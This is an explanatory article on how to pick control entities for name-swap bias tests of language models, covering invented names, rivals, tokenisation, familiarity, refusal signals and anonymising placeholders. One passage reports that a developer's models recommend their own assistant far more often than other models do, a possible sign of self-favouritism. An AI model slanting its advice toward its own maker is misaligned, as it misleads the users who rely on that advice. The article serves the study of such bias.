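# Choosing control entities for counterfactual substitution tests of language models

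## What a substitution test compares and what the control decides

A counterfactual substitution test is a method for finding out whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, treats a company, brand or person differently because of the name. The tester writes a prompt, collects the model's answers, changes the name and nothing else, and collects the answers again. Take this prompt:

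> Microsoft has offered a small manufacturer a three-year contract for data storage at the market price. On a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly would you recommend signing?

Replacing "Microsoft" with "Google" leaves the customer, the contract and the price unchanged. If the scores then differ by more than chance would explain, the change of name caused the difference.

The entity whose treatment is in question is the target entity, here Microsoft. Whatever takes its place for comparison is the control entity, which may be another firm, a made-up name or no name at all. Since a model usually picks its words partly at random, one answer to each version tells the tester very little. Testers therefore write a number of prompts, run each one many times with each name, and average:

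**estimated bias = mean score with the target − mean score with the control**

The test averages the model's ratings of the target and the control over the same prompts and the same number of repeated samples. A positive result means that the model rated the target above the control on average. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in which a user asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop and mentions a possible investment in an AI company. They changed only the company between versions and compared the whole distribution of answers across many samples.

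The method draws on work in social science and philosophy. In audit studies, social scientists send out matched applications that differ in one signalled trait and compare the responses. In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan put stereotypically white or black names on résumés. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, the philosopher Weinberger (2023) points out that such a study changes a signal for race, not race itself. Its result is therefore evidence of racial discrimination only if the names signal a difference in race and no other difference.

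Language-processing researchers began name swapping with text classifiers. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) swapped identity words in online comments. A classifier that flags abusive comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) applied the swap to language models in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They replaced each sensitive word in a prompt with its counterpart, kept the rest unchanged and compared the tone of the continuations. Across 1,000 continuations for each occupation, GPT-2's text was more positive when the prompt described a friend as a baker than as an accountant.

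### What a name brings with it

Changing a company's name can change several things at once, including whether the model recognises it. If the model does, it may associate the name with facts about the firm, such as its products or a lawsuit, and with a looser sense of its reputation. Even an unknown name can suggest a country or a sector, as "GmbH" suggests the German-speaking world and "Pharma" suggests medicines, and it can sound trustworthy or shady. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, proposed treating race as a bundle of elements that researchers can separate and study individually, and company names can be treated the same way.

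Substituting one entity for another can also change how the text is split into tokens, a difference human readers don't see. Tokens are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and a program called a tokeniser splits the text into them before the model processes it. In an example from *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025), "hello" stays in one piece if the vocabulary contains it and otherwise becomes "he" and "llo". Ideally the split would not affect the probability a model assigns to a string. But Lesci, Meister and colleagues estimated that in models with 850 million parameters, which is small by current standards, a string gets about 2.7 times as much probability if the vocabulary contains it whole.

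The same thing happens to names. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) note that "Emily" can be one token where "Emilee" is two. They ran nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter rolls through twelve tokenisers. About 23,000 names were single tokens in at least one tokeniser, but only 4,052 were in all twelve, so a pair of names with matching token counts in one model may not match in another. It is harder to tell how splitting a name affects a model's judgement, because names that are common in the training text also tend to get their own tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim to have separated the effect of tokenisation from that of frequency.

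An invented name may not be a neutral control. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested a search model that scores professional profiles against a query. Swapping one first name for another changed a profile's score by about 11% on average, substituting an invented string changed it by about 14%, and editing numbers changed it by 1.5%. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only five swap pairs for each kind of edit, but the invented strings clearly affected the scores. Kong observes that such a substitution also changes whether the text contains a recognisable name.

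Some of the change in a model's answers may have nothing to do with names. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes both the attribute being tested and the wording. When they switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the paraphrase test, a tester would have reported a sizeable gender effect.

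Survey researchers know this general problem as a failure of information equivalence. Two versions of a question are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything except the factor of interest. If they are not, the measured effect may not match the intended one. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that people who read that a country is "a democracy" also revise their guess about where it is. Résumé studies run the same risk. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) notes that changing the race on a CV might also lead readers to infer things about social class.

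Dafoe and colleagues tried spelling out the background details in every version. This evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. With companies, a tester also can't attach the same details to every name. "A German firm with 300 employees" can describe an unknown name, but it is false of "Microsoft", and the model may treat it as an error.

The choice of control is the other way of dealing with the bundle. If target and control share a stick, it appears in both means and the subtraction removes it. If only the target has it, it stays in the estimate. (This assumes that the sticks roughly add up. If fame matters more when the rest of the prompt is vague, say, the subtraction will not cancel so neatly.)

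### Four controls, four answers

Suppose Microsoft averages 7.4 on the storage prompt, and the tester then runs the prompt with four different controls. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Control | Mean score with the control | Estimated bias | Question the number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name ("A supplier has offered ...") | 6.8 | +0.6 | Does this name raise the score compared with leaving the supplier anonymous? |
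| Invented name | 6.2 | +1.2 | Does the model rate this firm above one it cannot know? |
| Obscure real firm | 6.9 | +0.5 | Does the model rate this firm above an existing one it knows little about? |
| Close rival | 7.3 | +0.1 | Does the model rate this firm above a similar, equally famous one? |

Every subtraction in the table is correct, yet one tester could report a strong bias towards Microsoft and another almost none, using the same answers from the same model.

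The arithmetic shows where the disagreement comes from. Write S(T) for the mean score with the target and S(C₁) and S(C₂) for the means with two controls. The gap between the two estimates is

[S(T) − S(C₁)] − [S(T) − S(C₂)] = S(C₂) − S(C₁)

and the target has dropped out. Replacing the blank with the invented name adds 0.6 to Microsoft's estimate, and it would add 0.6 to the estimate for any other firm in the same prompts. More samples do not help, because they shrink the random error and leave this gap where it is.

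The choice of control therefore matters little to a tester who only wants to rank firms against each other, provided that every firm gets the same one. It matters more when the tester claims that a model is for or against a firm. A firm scoring 6.5 would be 0.3 above the invented name and 0.3 below the blank, so the direction of the apparent bias would depend on the control. If the controls are close rivals, even the ranking can change, because each firm is then compared with a different control.

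The invented name scored 6.2, which is 0.6 below the score for no name, so half of the +1.2 comes from a low score for the control and not from a high score for Microsoft. The model could be scoring the name lower because it does not recognise it (an unfamiliarity penalty) or because this particular made-up name suggests poor quality. A tester cannot distinguish between these explanations using a single invented name.

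### What the tester wants to know

People run these tests for at least three different purposes, and a control that serves one of them can be useless for another.

A bank that scores company news with a language model may want to know whether names affect the scores at all, and so whether to remove them first. The right control is then the blank, the same prompt without a name, because the bank wants to measure the name's whole effect and doesn't need the control to cancel any part of it. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) measures bias this way. The model rates a sentence about financial performance from 1 to 5, and a company's bias is the score with its name in the prompt minus the score without it. This difference does not show which features of the name caused it.

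Other testers ask whether the model rewards fame. Their control should resemble the target in everything except how well known it is, which is hard to arrange because famous firms tend to be large, old and much written about. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) offered models ten identical products, one under a real brand and nine under invented ones, and the models picked the real brand in every valid trial. Because the test compared a famous brand only with invented ones, the result could reflect either a reward for fame or a refusal to recommend a name the model has never seen. The paper argues that the familiar name works only as a tiebreaker, and the preference gave way once an invented brand had some advantage in quality. To see whether more fame brings more favour, a tester needs real brands with different levels of fame. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), for example, includes a better-known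 and a less-known real brand alongside an invented one.

The remaining purpose is to check whether a model favours one particular entity, most obviously the company that built it. Here fame is a nuisance, and the natural control is a rival with about as much of it. Even that leaves a gap, because the rival may simply be worse. Other companies' models can help to fill it. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models name Claude, Anthropic's own assistant, in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other developers' models name it in 15% of theirs. If Claude's merits explained the 92%, the other models should presumably have noticed them too. (A model trained to introduce itself as Claude might also produce that name out of habit, which is not quite the same as favouritism.)

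In the invented example, the +0.1 against the close rival is relevant to favouritism but provides almost no information about the effect of fame, because the rival is famous too. The +1.2 against the invented name may include a large reward for fame, so it would be a mistake to quote it as evidence that the model favours Microsoft in particular.

### When a difference is bias

A difference in a model's scores for two names is not necessarily an error. A manufacturer about to sign a three-year storage contract has good reason to care whether the supplier will still exist in year three. If the model has information about Microsoft's record and none about the invented firm, good advice would take that difference into account.

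Some prompts already contain the answer. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether it describes Gates as a founder of Microsoft or a visitor. The model answered "founder", which is true of Gates but is not what the sentence describes. In cases like this, any effect of the name is an error, which is why Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, define entity bias only for texts that already determine the correct label.

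The line between legitimate inference and bias depends on whether the prompt implies that both names should get the same answer, even if that answer is unknown. For example, nobody knows the probability that the AI bubble will pop, and the prompt that Betley and colleagues used does not supply it, but the probability is the same whichever company the user is thinking of investing in.

Many realistic prompts fall somewhere in between. A sensible reader asked to rate a company from a page of its accounts would still give its reputation some weight, but less as the page provides more evidence. An explicit instruction can rule out using reputation at all. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), a model had to rank shares strictly by the figures supplied, so any change in a company's rank caused by its name violated the instruction.

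Where the names stand for groups of people, facts alone may not decide whether a difference in the model's output is a fault. Garg and colleagues exempted what they called asymmetric counterfactuals, pairs that should not get equal scores, such as "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed still count any difference between groups as a fault. They separate questions of fact from questions of value. It is a fact that the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that treats the sexes alike on this point is mistaken. Whether a lender may use a group trait that happens to predict repayment is a question of value, and the tester has to say which value the test assumes.

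No control can establish whether a model's sensitivity to a factor is appropriate. Yang and colleagues say their method measures how sensitive a model is, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate, and the same is true of the subtraction in every substitution test. A tester can establish that a model rates Microsoft 1.2 points above an invented supplier, but would still have to argue separately that a careful adviser would not have done the same.

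## How a name's familiarity changes a model's answers

In the storage example, the invented supplier scored 0.6 points below a supplier with no name, and one possible reason was that the model did not recognise the name. How often a name occurs in the training text affects how the tokeniser splits it, how the model represents it internally and how much the model can recall about its bearer, and any of these steps may affect the answer. Researchers have good evidence for the early steps and for the effect on answers to factual questions about the name, but the evidence for ratings and recommendations is more indirect.

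### Rare names inside a model

In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 American first names appeared in the training text of four early language models (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet), or in the closest public substitute for it. They labelled each name with the gender and racial group that most often has it. In C4, the web text used to train T5, the median white male name occurred about 163,000 times and the median Hispanic female name about 13,000 times.

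Wolfe and Caliskan also measured the rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether the name is a single token. This correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.63 in T5 to 0.84 in BERT. BERT's tokeniser kept 62% of the white male names whole and 8% of the black female ones.

The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, its representation, and revises the list layer by layer using the surrounding words. Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name "Taylor", substituted every other name in turn, and compared each name's representations across the sentences. Rare names changed less from one sentence to the next, with rank correlations between frequency and similarity of −0.52 to −0.76. A description of a person or firm might therefore affect a common name more than a rare one, although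 the experiment measured only representations, not answers.

Wolfe and Caliskan attributed the result to overfitting, arguing that the models had seen each rare name in so few contexts that they more or less reproduced those contexts. Part of the evidence for this explanation no longer holds. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) reported a bug in the code that compared a name's later representations with its initial one. After fixing it, he could no longer show a link between that comparison and frequency. The bug did not affect the comparison across sentences, which used a different measure.

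The 2021 paper also contains weak evidence of something close to an unfamiliarity penalty. Among non-white names in BERT, rarer ones were closer to unpleasant words, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness on the longer of two word lists. On the shorter list the correlation was −0.02, and GPT-2 showed almost no relationship on either list.

All four models are old. Newer models have seen far more text, but word frequency still affects them. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether more recent models can tell that one statement follows from another. The models did better when word frequencies pointed towards the right answer than when the frequencies pointed away from it. This result concerns words in general, so it makes an effect of name frequency plausible but doesn't measure one.

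### Names with a famous bearer

A name can also be frequent because many texts mention one person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave models prompts that ended in a first name and checked whether the next word was a famous surname. After "Donald" on its own, the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 71%. The probability rose to 99% in a sentence about a CNN report and was still 34% in "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". The context could also change which celebrity came up, as when "Marco" led to "Rubio" in the news sentence and to "Polo" in a sentence about a biography.

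The training text strongly affected which surnames a model produced. Given only a first name, the same GPT-2 model produced the surname of a prominent news figure in 51% of cases, while the original GPT, which OpenAI had trained on fiction, never did.

These associations also appeared in text the models generated. Shwartz and colleagues generated 50 continuations of "Donald is a" and did the same for the other names. A sentiment classifier gave the "Donald" texts an average negativity of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for the average name. They also swapped the two names in 26 reading-comprehension templates, where the swap should not have affected the answer. The answer changed in 0.2% to 15.7% of cases, depending on the model and its extra training. For RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, it changed in 9.8% of cases across all names and 34.6% of swaps involving "Hillary".

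The lowest rates came from models trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles full of interchangeable names. Shwartz and colleagues suspect that this training taught the models to treat names as generic. The effect is therefore not inevitable, but a tester can't assume that a made-up person's name is free of associations. If a control character is named Donald, for example, a model's answers may partly reflect what it learned about Donald Trump.

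### Known names, unknown names and the default refusal

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer questions about people they don't recognize. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal signal behind these refusals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, all small open models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts recorded there. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

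They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many components that are each active on only some inputs. A few components were active almost exclusively on known names and a few others on unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. Changing a single letter or word could change which component was active. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated a "known" component, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated an "unknown" one.

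Ferrando and colleagues also changed these components directly. When they turned up the "unknown" component in the smaller Gemma model, it declined almost every question, even one about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the component from the model's weights, the model refused much less often. The larger models showed the same effects less strongly.

The "unknown" signal seems to make a model draw less on facts about a name, as well as triggering refusals. When a model answers a factual question, attention heads carry facts from the name's tokens to the position where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names, and turning up the "unknown" component reduced their attention to known names too.

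*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In a conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" components is active by default and leads the model to refuse. Components for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. If the name is familiar, "known entity" components suppress the refusal and the model can answer.

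When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered basketball. When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it could not find a record of him. When they artificially activated the "known" components for Batkin, it named a sport more or less at random, sometimes chess. Without the chat format, it also guessed, answering pickleball. This suggests that the model first learned to fill gaps with plausible answers and later learned to refuse when it was trained as an assistant.

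A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Lindsey and colleagues propose that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper of his. Models may therefore invent more answers about half-known names than about unknown ones.

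Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" components was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be very strong compared with the components' normal activity. Their method also gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Neither team asked a model for a rating. A model can sensibly answer "How strongly would you recommend signing?" even if it doesn't know the supplier, so it is less likely to refuse outright than when asked about Batkin's sport. It still seems reasonable to expect milder effects of the same kind. The model might hedge and advise the customer to check the supplier first, which would probably lower the score. Or it might ignore the name and give the score it would give a typical supplier.

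This kind of default score isn't necessarily low. An unknown control will score higher than a target with a terrible reputation, so the tester will see a bonus for unfamiliarity.

Refusals can also distort mean scores. Suppose the model gives Microsoft a score every time but declines to score the invented supplier 30% of the time. The invented supplier's mean then covers only the other 70% of samples, which may well be the more favourable ones. A tester who drops the refusals without reporting them could miss most of the effect of unfamiliarity.

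### Token count, popularity and race

The frequency, token count and demographics of first names are correlated, so an apparent effect of one may be due to another. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the effects of race and gender from those of token count. They chose 686 first names, with up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens. The test questions came from Social IQa, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday social situations, where the characters' names should not affect the answer.

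An and Rudinger added wrong answers containing particular words to questions that included a given name, and recorded how often BERT chose them. When the name was "Nichelle", for example, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. Repeating this for hundreds of words gave each name a profile of errors. An and Rudinger then tried to sort the names into their groups using only these profiles, which would succeed about half the time if the model treated two groups alike.

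The sorting was nearly perfect for most pairs of groups. Profiles of single-token black female names differed from those of single-token white female names, so race mattered even when token count was the same. Profiles of one-token and three-token black female names also differed, so token count, or something that goes with it, mattered even when race and gender were the same. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same pattern less clearly.

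A correlated factor such as name frequency could explain the result, because the design balanced token count but not frequency. Three-token names are mostly rarer than one-token names. The method also shows only that the model treats two groups differently, not which it treats worse.

Later work has found less sign of an effect of token count as such. In the search-model study by Kong, 44 of the 60 first names split into several pieces, but not evenly:

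| Names associated with | Names in the study | Split into several pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 10 | 8 |
| Black people | 18 | 16 |
| Hispanic people | 14 | 12 |
| White people | 18 | 8 |

Race and token count are therefore partly confounded in this set. A tester who wanted only single-token names could choose from ten white names and two black ones.

Kong controlled for token count statistically instead. Pairs of names that differed in gender still moved the search scores more than pairs that did not. Differences in race had a smaller effect, which was significant in only some analyses. Differences in token count and frequency had no significant effect. An earlier version reported a significant effect of token count, but that was the frequency term, mislabeled. Spelling is a further complication, because short letter sequences predicted a name's effect about as well as race and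 gender together did.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, compared popularity directly with gender, age and race. They gave small open models a sentence with its subject missing, such as "... just celebrated a 45th birthday", and asked which of two first names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex among American babies of the 1980s and the 2010s. Each model gave 60,000 answers, one for each of 30 sentences in each of 2,000 rounds. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, for a total of 300,000 answers.

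The table gives their regression coefficients as odds ratios. A value of 1.5 means the odds of choosing a name are 1.5 times as high for a one-unit difference in the attribute, and 1.0 means no effect.

| Model family | Less typically male | Older | More popular | More typically white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
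| Gemma | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Averaging the coefficients gives odds of about 1.7 for gender, 1.4 for age, 1.3 for popularity and 1.1 for race. The coefficients are a safer comparison than the multiples in the paper's text, which are not on one scale for all four attributes. Popularity mattered about as much as age and clearly more than race, although it hardly mattered in the Llama model. Token count made no visible difference to which names the models chose. The order of the two names mattered far more than any attribute, with odds of 2.5 to 22 in favour of the first.

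I would not read the popularity figure as the size of an unfamiliarity penalty.

All the names were among the most popular of their decade, so none would have been unfamiliar to the models. The difference in answers between a familiar name and an unfamiliar one could be much larger. Popularity was also measured by the number of babies given the name, which is only roughly related to how often it appears in training text. Some of the preferences are sensible, since an older name is a better guess for someone turning 45.

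### Measuring familiarity

A tester can use several measures to match a control to a target on familiarity, or at least to report how much they differ. The most obvious is how often each name occurs in the model's training text. Most developers do not publish that text, so the tester has to count in a public collection such as C4 and hope that it is similar. String counts also combine everything that shares a name, so the count for "Apple" includes the fruit in recipes and the count for "Donald" includes many different people.

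Search volume and encyclopedia page views are easy to obtain, but they measure what people look up rather than the written text a model learns from. A maker of industrial valves may appear in thousands of filings and trade articles even though hardly anyone searches for it. Conversely, Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, give the example of a website that tracked US visa appointments and had a peak audience of nearly a million, yet was recognised by only 39% of the models they tested. They attribute this to users passing on what the site did but seldom its name.

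Page views predicted recognition somewhat better for 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. Peak page views explained 34% of the variation in how many models recognised an event, and the duration of interest added little. Page views also tracked recognition closely for celebrities, but often not for the creators of technical tools. Academic citations explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition of researchers.

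Token count is the easiest measure of familiarity to compute and probably the worst for companies, even within a single tokeniser. A tokeniser can keep every word of a made-up firm's name whole because the words are common, yet split a well-known firm's unusual name into fragments.

The alternative is to ask the model about the entity and check the answer. Li and Shi did this with 36 models for 4,685 people, tools, companies and other entities. In their knowledge probe, they gave the model a name and a short description, asked for what it knew, and told it to answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the entity. A second model then marked the answer against a reference text. An answer counted as recognition only if it contained a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the description. For a firm described as a Norwegian logistics company, for instance, "it runs warehouses in Norway"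 would not count.

Li and Shi put fictional entities through the same procedure to check whether lucky guesses had inflated the scores. At most 2% of the answers about fictional people and tools counted as recognition, compared with 6% for fictional papers, because a descriptive title makes a paper's content easier to guess.

An open question of this kind can detect knowledge that fixed questions, such as those Ferrando and colleagues used, can miss. A model may know a firm's products but not its founder, so a quiz about founders would wrongly classify the firm as unknown. However, the result of an open question depends on who marks the answers. Li and Shi had three models mark them, and all three models ranked the groups of entities in the same order, but one was stricter throughout. A comparison between two entities in the same run is therefore more reliable than the share of models that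 recognise an entity.

Asking a model directly whether it knows a name is an unreliable test of familiarity. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B "Are you sure you know" a given entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Li and Shi had models say which of two entities they recognised better. The resulting ranking matched recognition across all 36 models well (rank correlation 0.83), but a model's own ranking was almost unrelated to what that model had shown it knew. The models' answers apparently reflected how famous a name is in general. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of familiarity. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that, in Llama 3.1 8B, the internal signal for whether a question has an answer is separate from the one for whether the model will decline.

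A substitution test depends on whether the model under test recognises the name, because recognition switches off the refusal and gives the model facts to draw on. Corpus counts and page views can only predict recognition. Even Li and Shi's score is an average over models, so a score showing that half of them recognise an entity does not establish whether the tester's model does. The tester should therefore run the probe on that model several times, with the same settings as the main test. If the model can search the web during the test, it may look up a name it does not recognise, and a probe without search will then understate the information available to it.

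The probe's language seems to matter less. When Li and Shi repeated the probe in Chinese for 240 entities, no group's recognition rate changed by more than four percentage points.

A probe cannot fully replace frequency counts, because it tests for knowledge of a particular person, and a first name in a test about job applicants doesn't refer to anyone the model could have learned about. Bhetwal and colleagues still found that most of their models favored the more popular of two such names. For names of private individuals, testers therefore have to use counts, and should also check whether the name is associated with someone famous.

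## Placeholders and invented names as controls

A tester can avoid the work of matching a control to a target on familiarity by choosing a control about which the model has no information. The tester can leave the name out, replace it with a placeholder such as "Company A", or make up a name. An unnamed supplier could be any supplier, including Microsoft, but a supplier whose name is unfamiliar to a model trained on a large amount of text is probably small, new or obscure. A sensible reader might therefore rate the invented supplier lower, even without disliking unfamiliar names in themselves.

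### Leaving the name out

*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, which compares scores with and without the name, writes the bias for a company as

**β = s_b − s_u**

where s_b is the sentiment score with the name and s_u the score without it. Since scores run from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), β can lie anywhere from −4 to +4. The texts came from earnings summaries that companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange published between 2019 and 2023. The counts for the seven models give these shares:

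| Model | Pairs of scores | Name raised the score | Name lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10,249 | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10,241 | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10,240 | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10,249 | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9,950 | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10,192 | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 1,876 | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Most changes were one point. Naming the company raised GPT-4o's score almost three times as often as it lowered it, while Claude 3 Haiku's score fell more than five times as often as it rose. The counts cover thousands of reports, so these shifts probably reflect each model's response to company names in general rather than its associations with individual firms. If GPT-4o gives a particular firm an extra point, the general shift could be the reason. Subtracting the average β across all firms would remove that shift.

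In six of the seven models, the companies that gained from being named were larger on average than the companies that lost, which would fit a small reward for fame. The exception was GPT-3.5, where the smaller companies gained. (The paper's own text reads that result the wrong way round, as a bias against small companies.)

The measure has some weaknesses. The paper does not report how often a model's score changed when the same prompt was repeated, so some of the differences may be noise. Qwen2 7B gave a usable pair of scores in fewer than a fifth of cases, and its low rate of change is based only on those. The prompt meant to omit the company's name may sometimes have included it. The two prompts differ only in their instructions, and the paper's sample text, from Nissan's accounts, mentions "the Nissan Group". The paper describes no step for removing such mentions. Where they remained,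 β measures the effect of adding another mention of the company.

When a prompt leaves out a detail, a model may also default to a typical case. For example, it may treat a prompt with no racial cue as being about a White person.

### Hindsight and distraction in financial news

Finance researchers began using placeholders because they test trading strategies on old news, and a model's training data may include what happened next. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) call this look-ahead bias. They distinguish it from a distraction effect, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the reading of a text. Their example is the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which by itself is neither good nor bad news. Look-ahead bias might lead a model to label it bad news because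 those earnings were poor, while the distraction effect might lead it to label it good news because Google did well that year.

Glasserman and Lin replaced each company's name in headlines with "Blahblahblah". Their program removed punctuation and endings such as "Inc" from the official name, compared the result with every stretch of the headline of the same length or shorter, and replaced any stretch that was similar enough. It could therefore match "Costco" to "Costco Wholesale Corporation". It also searched for abbreviations such as "IBM" and for up to 20 of the company's products and services, so it replaced "Xbox" as well as "Microsoft". Two other strings, the alphabet and "JREBEvphod", gave similar results, which suggests that the choice of placeholder did not matter much.

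GPT-3.5 then judged whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price, and a simulated portfolio bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. In the years covered by the model's training data, the portfolio earned more with placeholders than with the original headlines. It made 31.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day compared with 25.1 on headlines collected from the web, and 13.8 compared with 10.7 on Thomson Reuters headlines about large firms. Only the second difference was significant at the 5% level. Since hindsight could only have helped the version with real names, Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction reduced returns more than hindsight raised them. After the training period, neither difference was significant.

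Placeholders raised the share of neutral verdicts from 67% to 74% in the Thomson Reuters set but lowered it from 63% to 45% in the web set. A placeholder can evidently make a model more or less likely to give a firm answer, depending on the texts around it.

### What else a placeholder removes

A company's name can help a reader understand the rest of the text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs. The news suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but it may suggest cost discipline at a profitable technology company. If the text reads "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", a reader can't tell the two cases apart.

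To measure this loss, Wu and colleagues used 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls held after GPT-4o mini's training data ended, so the model could not have relied on knowledge of later events. From each original transcript and two anonymised versions, the model estimated how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade the firm's credit within a year. For the first version, a program replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders. For the second, a language model masked the text and tried to identify the firm. If it succeeded, it paraphrased the text and tried again, for up to three rounds.

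All three scores predicted real downgrades, but the original score predicted them best. A one-standard-deviation increase in the original score was associated with a 6.1 percentage point increase in the chance of a downgrade, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 for the anonymised scores. The anonymised scores added no detectable predictive power to a regression that included the original score.

The loss came from masking numbers as well as company names. The figure recovered from 4.7 to 5.8 when the program masked everything except numbers, and by the same amount when it spared only the names of people, organisations and national, religious or political groups. A substitution test that removes one name and keeps the numbers should therefore cause a smaller loss than the masking did in these transcripts.

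Wu and colleagues had the model score ten risk factors and quote a passage for each. When both versions of the text supplied evidence on a factor, the model usually rated the risk higher in the anonymised one. For liquidity, cash flow and two other financial factors, the program's placeholders added three to four percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute about three-fifths of the lost predictive power to the model reading the same passage differently, and the rest to it citing other passages or none.

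If placeholders also lower ratings in a bias test, every named target will look favoured. An unfamiliarity penalty would skew the comparison in the same direction, but here the cause would be missing context rather than a strange name.

The form of the placeholder also matters. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, compared five kinds of placeholder on GPT-4o mini. "London" might become a numbered code such as "LOC-1", a category label such as "[CITY]", a partly hidden word, a random string or simply "[REDACTED]". On a set of multi-step reasoning problems, the model scored 0.70 with numbered codes, close to its score on the original text, but 0.58 with category labels and 0.52 with "[REDACTED]".

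The likely reason is that labels and redaction give different entities the same name, so the model cannot tell London from Berlin. (Some of the loss may be an artefact, because the marking program checked answers against the original names.) Redaction cannot cause this confusion in a prompt that mentions only one company, but each company needs its own code in a prompt that compares several.

Scores tended to fall more for stronger models. Across eleven benchmarks, numbered codes lowered Qwen2.5 72B's scores by an average of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the weakest model, which started from lower scores. When Deußer and colleagues added a note to some prompts saying that the text was anonymised, GPT-4o mini's scores barely changed.

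### Companies that models recognise anyway

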